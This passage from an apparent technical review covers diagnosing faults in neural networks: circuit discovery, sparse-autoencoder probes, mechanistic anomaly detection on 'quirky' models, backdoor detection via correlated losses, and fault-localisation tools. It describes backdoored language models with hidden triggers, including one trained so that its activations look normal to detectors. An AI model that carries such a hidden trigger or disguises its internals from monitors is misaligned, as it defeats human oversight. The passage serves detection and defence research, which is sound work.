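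Exact patching gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small, but in the built network it ranked true connections below false ones more often than not. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given this slow method too few examples, and that it can miss joint effects because it tests each connection separately. Attribution with mean values ranked connections well in the built network but had poor faithfulness in GPT-2 small. Because the two columns come from different networks, they don't prove that faithful circuits contain the wrong parts. They do show that a researcher can't choose a method for locating parts solely by how well its circuits imitate the model.

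The entries to the 2025 shared task improved mainly on imitation. Averaging the scores of several methods helped, as did discarding connections whose estimated effect was positive on some samples of the data and negative on others. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner and reported no scores for the new methods on the network with the known circuit. A connection whose effect changes sign is as difficult to use in diagnosis as an attention head that performs several functions.

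### Predicting from latents or from whole activations

Sparse probes are classifiers that use only a few latents. They compete with linear probes, which can use every coordinate of the activation. If latents stand for real concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data, which should help most when data are poor.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes sometimes beat ordinary methods on individual datasets, but the researchers could not find a way to add them to a toolkit of ordinary methods that consistently improved on the toolkit alone. SAEs also seemed useful for spotting misleading correlations and bad data, but simpler baselines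 achieved similar results.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion on a task closer to practical use, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained probes and tested them on kinds of prompt that differed from the training data. Linear probes did better than SAEs and needed little compute. The team reduced its basic research on SAEs because of this and parallel work. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), by the end of the year the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to work that it could check on concrete tasks.

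These results concern the SAEs that existed at the time. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says that some future form of SAE might help with understanding or monitoring networks, but it distinguishes this hope from a belief in current SAEs.

There is little reason to split the activation into latents before training a linear probe to predict a property that one can already label. However, even a good probe doesn't locate a fault. It computes a weighted sum over the whole activation, and the weights show which combination of numbers goes with the label, but not which part of the network produced that combination or whether a later layer uses it. A probe also needs examples of whatever it is meant to detect, and there are none for a fault nobody has seen yet.

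### An alarm that names no component

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, proposed a way round this in 2022, called mechanistic anomaly detection. For example, a network might predict whether a security camera will show a diamond in a vault. On ordinary inputs it predicts "yes" because the diamond is there. On a new input it might predict "yes" because a thief has tampered with the camera. The network presumably reaches these two answers in different ways, so the method would flag the new input without anyone having to understand either mechanism.

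The method starts from a trusted set of inputs on which the network works normally, and tests whether its output on a new input arises in the same way. In Reiter's terms, the list has one component, the network's processing of the new input, and the trusted set defines what is normal for it. Because there is only one component, a diagnosis can't narrow the search.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea on models with a planted habit. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on about ten question sets, such as arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text. The models learned to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group (including "Alice") and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another (including "Bob"). The researchers trained the detectors only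 on easy questions with names from the first group, then tested them on hard questions with new names from both groups.

One of the simplest detectors uses the Mahalanobis distance d between an activation x and the trusted activations:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the trusted activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary in each direction. A shift of 2 in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.5 counts as a distance of 4, while a shift of 3 in a direction with a standard deviation of 3 counts as a distance of 1.

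The researchers applied this distance to raw activations, to SAE latents (ignoring correlations between them) and to attributions, which estimate each attention head's effect on the choice between "Yes" and "No". The AUROC here is the chance that a Bob prompt scores higher than an Alice prompt.

| What the detector uses | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.82 | 0.74 |
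| Attributions | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| SAE latents | not reported | 0.73 |

Features and attributions gave no reliable advantage over raw activations. Across datasets and layers, the scores of a detector that counted unfamiliar SAE latents correlated at 0.99 with those of the raw-activation detector, so the two apparently made the same distinction. The scores of attribution detectors correlated less closely with those of the raw-activation detector, at 0.60. Attribution detectors occasionally worked a little where raw activations failed, but simply combining the two methods did not help.

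The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In Llama, the mean AUROC over all methods was 0.93 for addition but about chance for city populations (0.49) and sentiment (0.53).

EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* had already reported that attribution methods did not consistently beat activations alone. Its sequel, *mad research update 2*, considers whether the detectors failed on Llama because the planted habit was too weak. Llama was less quirky than Mistral on the difficult tasks, but on several of them it still clearly behaved differently for Bob. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop important anomalous behaviour that its methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work lower priority.

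In these experiments, a detector can be right to raise an alarm even when the answer is correct. Bob's rule of thumb sometimes gives the right answer, and Mistral's raw-activation detector did slightly better on those questions (0.83) than on questions where Bob's answer was wrong (0.79). A detector of unusual mechanisms should produce this result, but so would a detector that responded to the names. Johnston and colleagues had found evidence that detectors responded to names in an earlier version with just two names, since adding more made detection harder on most datasets.

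### Comparing inputs by the weights they depend on

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, detect planted backdoors, like those that CARE removed, without examining activations at all. They take many samples of slightly altered weights close to the trained ones. For each sample, they record the network's loss on every trusted example and on the new input, using the network's own original answer as the correct label for the new input. The score is

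score(x) = average over trusted examples z of corr[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)],

where ℓ is the loss, w is the altered weights, ŷ is the original answer and the correlation runs over the samples of w. If an alteration damages the network's means of recognizing wings, its losses on two photographs of aeroplanes should rise together. If it calls a third picture an aeroplane because of a planted chequered pattern, the loss on that picture need not follow. A low score therefore raises the alarm.

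They compared this method with four detectors that use activations. In one backdoor, a fixed tag in the prompt triggered a hostile reply. In another, the trigger was a biography from which the model could infer that the user was a software engineer. A third model had extra training to make its activations look normal when the trigger was present. The table shows the AUROCs.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation detector | Correlated losses |
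|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B, after 1,024 training examples | 0.78 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B, after 4,096 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Disguised activations | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

These results are much better than those for the quirky models, but the tests differ. The backdoored models gave the same short hostile reply whenever the trigger worked, whereas Bob gave plausible answers that varied with the question. The new method also needs many passes through the network, so Keenan and colleagues propose first running an activation detector that takes little compute, then using their method to confirm its alarms.

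Keenan and colleagues argue that their method works because a hidden mechanism must leave normal behaviour intact, so it should depend mostly on directions in weight space along which the weights can change without affecting the trusted examples. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), a study of models deliberately trained with harmless triggers, raises the possibility that a backdoor inserted during pretraining works through the model's normal machinery, in which case a search for unusual activations could miss it. Keenan and colleagues don't use activations, but they too assume that the backdoor relies on something the trusted examples don't use. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which triggers did produce abnormal activations, so detection may depend heavily on how the backdoor enters the model.

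### From an alarm to a repair

An alarm is enough reason to withhold an answer, send the input to a person or leave a suspicious example out of further training. How useful it is depends on how rare the anomalies are. Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold so that, for example, 5% of trusted inputs raise an alarm. At that threshold, if 100 prompts in a million are anomalous and the detector catches all of them, it will also flag about 50,000 normal ones, so only about one alarm in 500 will be real.

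The correlations between losses can sort the flagged inputs, but tracing the cause requires something more specific. In a model with two planted backdoors, the inputs that triggered each backdoor formed their own cluster, separate from normal inputs. A researcher could then patch activations within one cluster, where the inputs probably share a fault, instead of searching for a single cause for all the flagged inputs.

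SAE latents may also be useful here despite their mediocre scores. The detector that counts latents never active on trusted inputs had about the same AUROC on Llama as raw activations (both 0.74), but it also produces a list of those latents, which a researcher could ablate one by one. Until someone does, they are only possible causes of the anomalous behavior, since an unfamiliar name or topic would also activate latents that were never active on trusted inputs.

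Repair needs its own test. For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues compared their alarms with defences that change the network, using a rating that combines two effects of a defence:

rating = (fall in the backdoor's success rate − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

Doing nothing scores 0.5. Adversarial neuron pruning, which removes the neurons that seem to carry the backdoor, averaged 0.93 on a dataset of small photographs in ten classes but only 0.59 on the larger Tiny ImageNet. One version of the alarm scored 0.94 and 0.91 on the same datasets. The comparison favours the alarm because the researchers chose the threshold that gave it the highest score. Even so, removing neurons repaired some networks well and others hardly at all, so CARE's success with backdoors may not extend to every network.

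After successful pruning, the network can answer a triggered input correctly, whereas an alarm leaves the backdoor in place and only stops the system from using the answer. Backdoor Collapse, a defence mentioned in *Shared Latent Structures*, aims to repair the model without a list of parts, by fine-tuning it to neutralize representations that different backdoors share.

### Faults in the training program

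Software engineers often diagnose the program that trains the network instead of the network itself. Their components are the program's settings, such as the learning rate, the loss function and the number of passes through the data. These settings are easy to list, each has a defined range of values, and accepted good practice provides rough norms for them. Hamscher and Davis's advice to match the components to the available repairs supports this choice when retraining the network is practical.

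*An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared four tools of this kind on 22 faulty programs for training small networks. Thirteen contained artificial faults. The other nine contained real faults from problems that programmers had posted online, and were the only ones from an original collection of 58 that could be reliably reproduced. Three of the tools apply fixed rules to the program or to measurements taken during training. The fourth, DeepFD, trains classifiers on many deliberately broken programs and uses them to recognize faults in a new one.

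The results were poor at first. The best average recall (the share of true faults that a tool identified) was 0.31, and the best precision (the share of faults a tool reported that were real) was 0.23. One tool recommended the same function for the last layer in 20 of the 22 programs, although most of those programs already used it.

Humbatova and colleagues suspected that the answer key was too narrow, since changing a different setting might have fixed the same problem. They searched for alternatives by altering one setting at a time, retraining each network ten times and keeping changes that did at least as well. They found an average of 69 alternative repairs for each artificial fault and 28 for each real one. Adding these to the answer key raised DeepFD's recall to 0.61 and its precision to 0.41.

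Even experimenters who planted a fault themselves may not know every change that would repair it. Any of the 69 alternatives is acceptable to someone who only wants a working network, but a change that repairs the network doesn't necessarily show what went wrong. For example, a higher learning rate may compensate for badly chosen initial weights even though the original learning rate wasn't the fault.

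These tools were made for small classifiers. DeepFD trains each faulty network 20 times, which would be impractical for a large language model. The settings the tools examine also affect everything the network learns. A bad learning rate could explain why a network is poor at geography, but it is unlikely to explain why the network locates the Louvre correctly and places the Colosseum in Paris. Individual training examples are a more likely cause of that error. Some of the tools check whether the data as a whole are badly prepared, but none of them identifies which training document caused a specific error.
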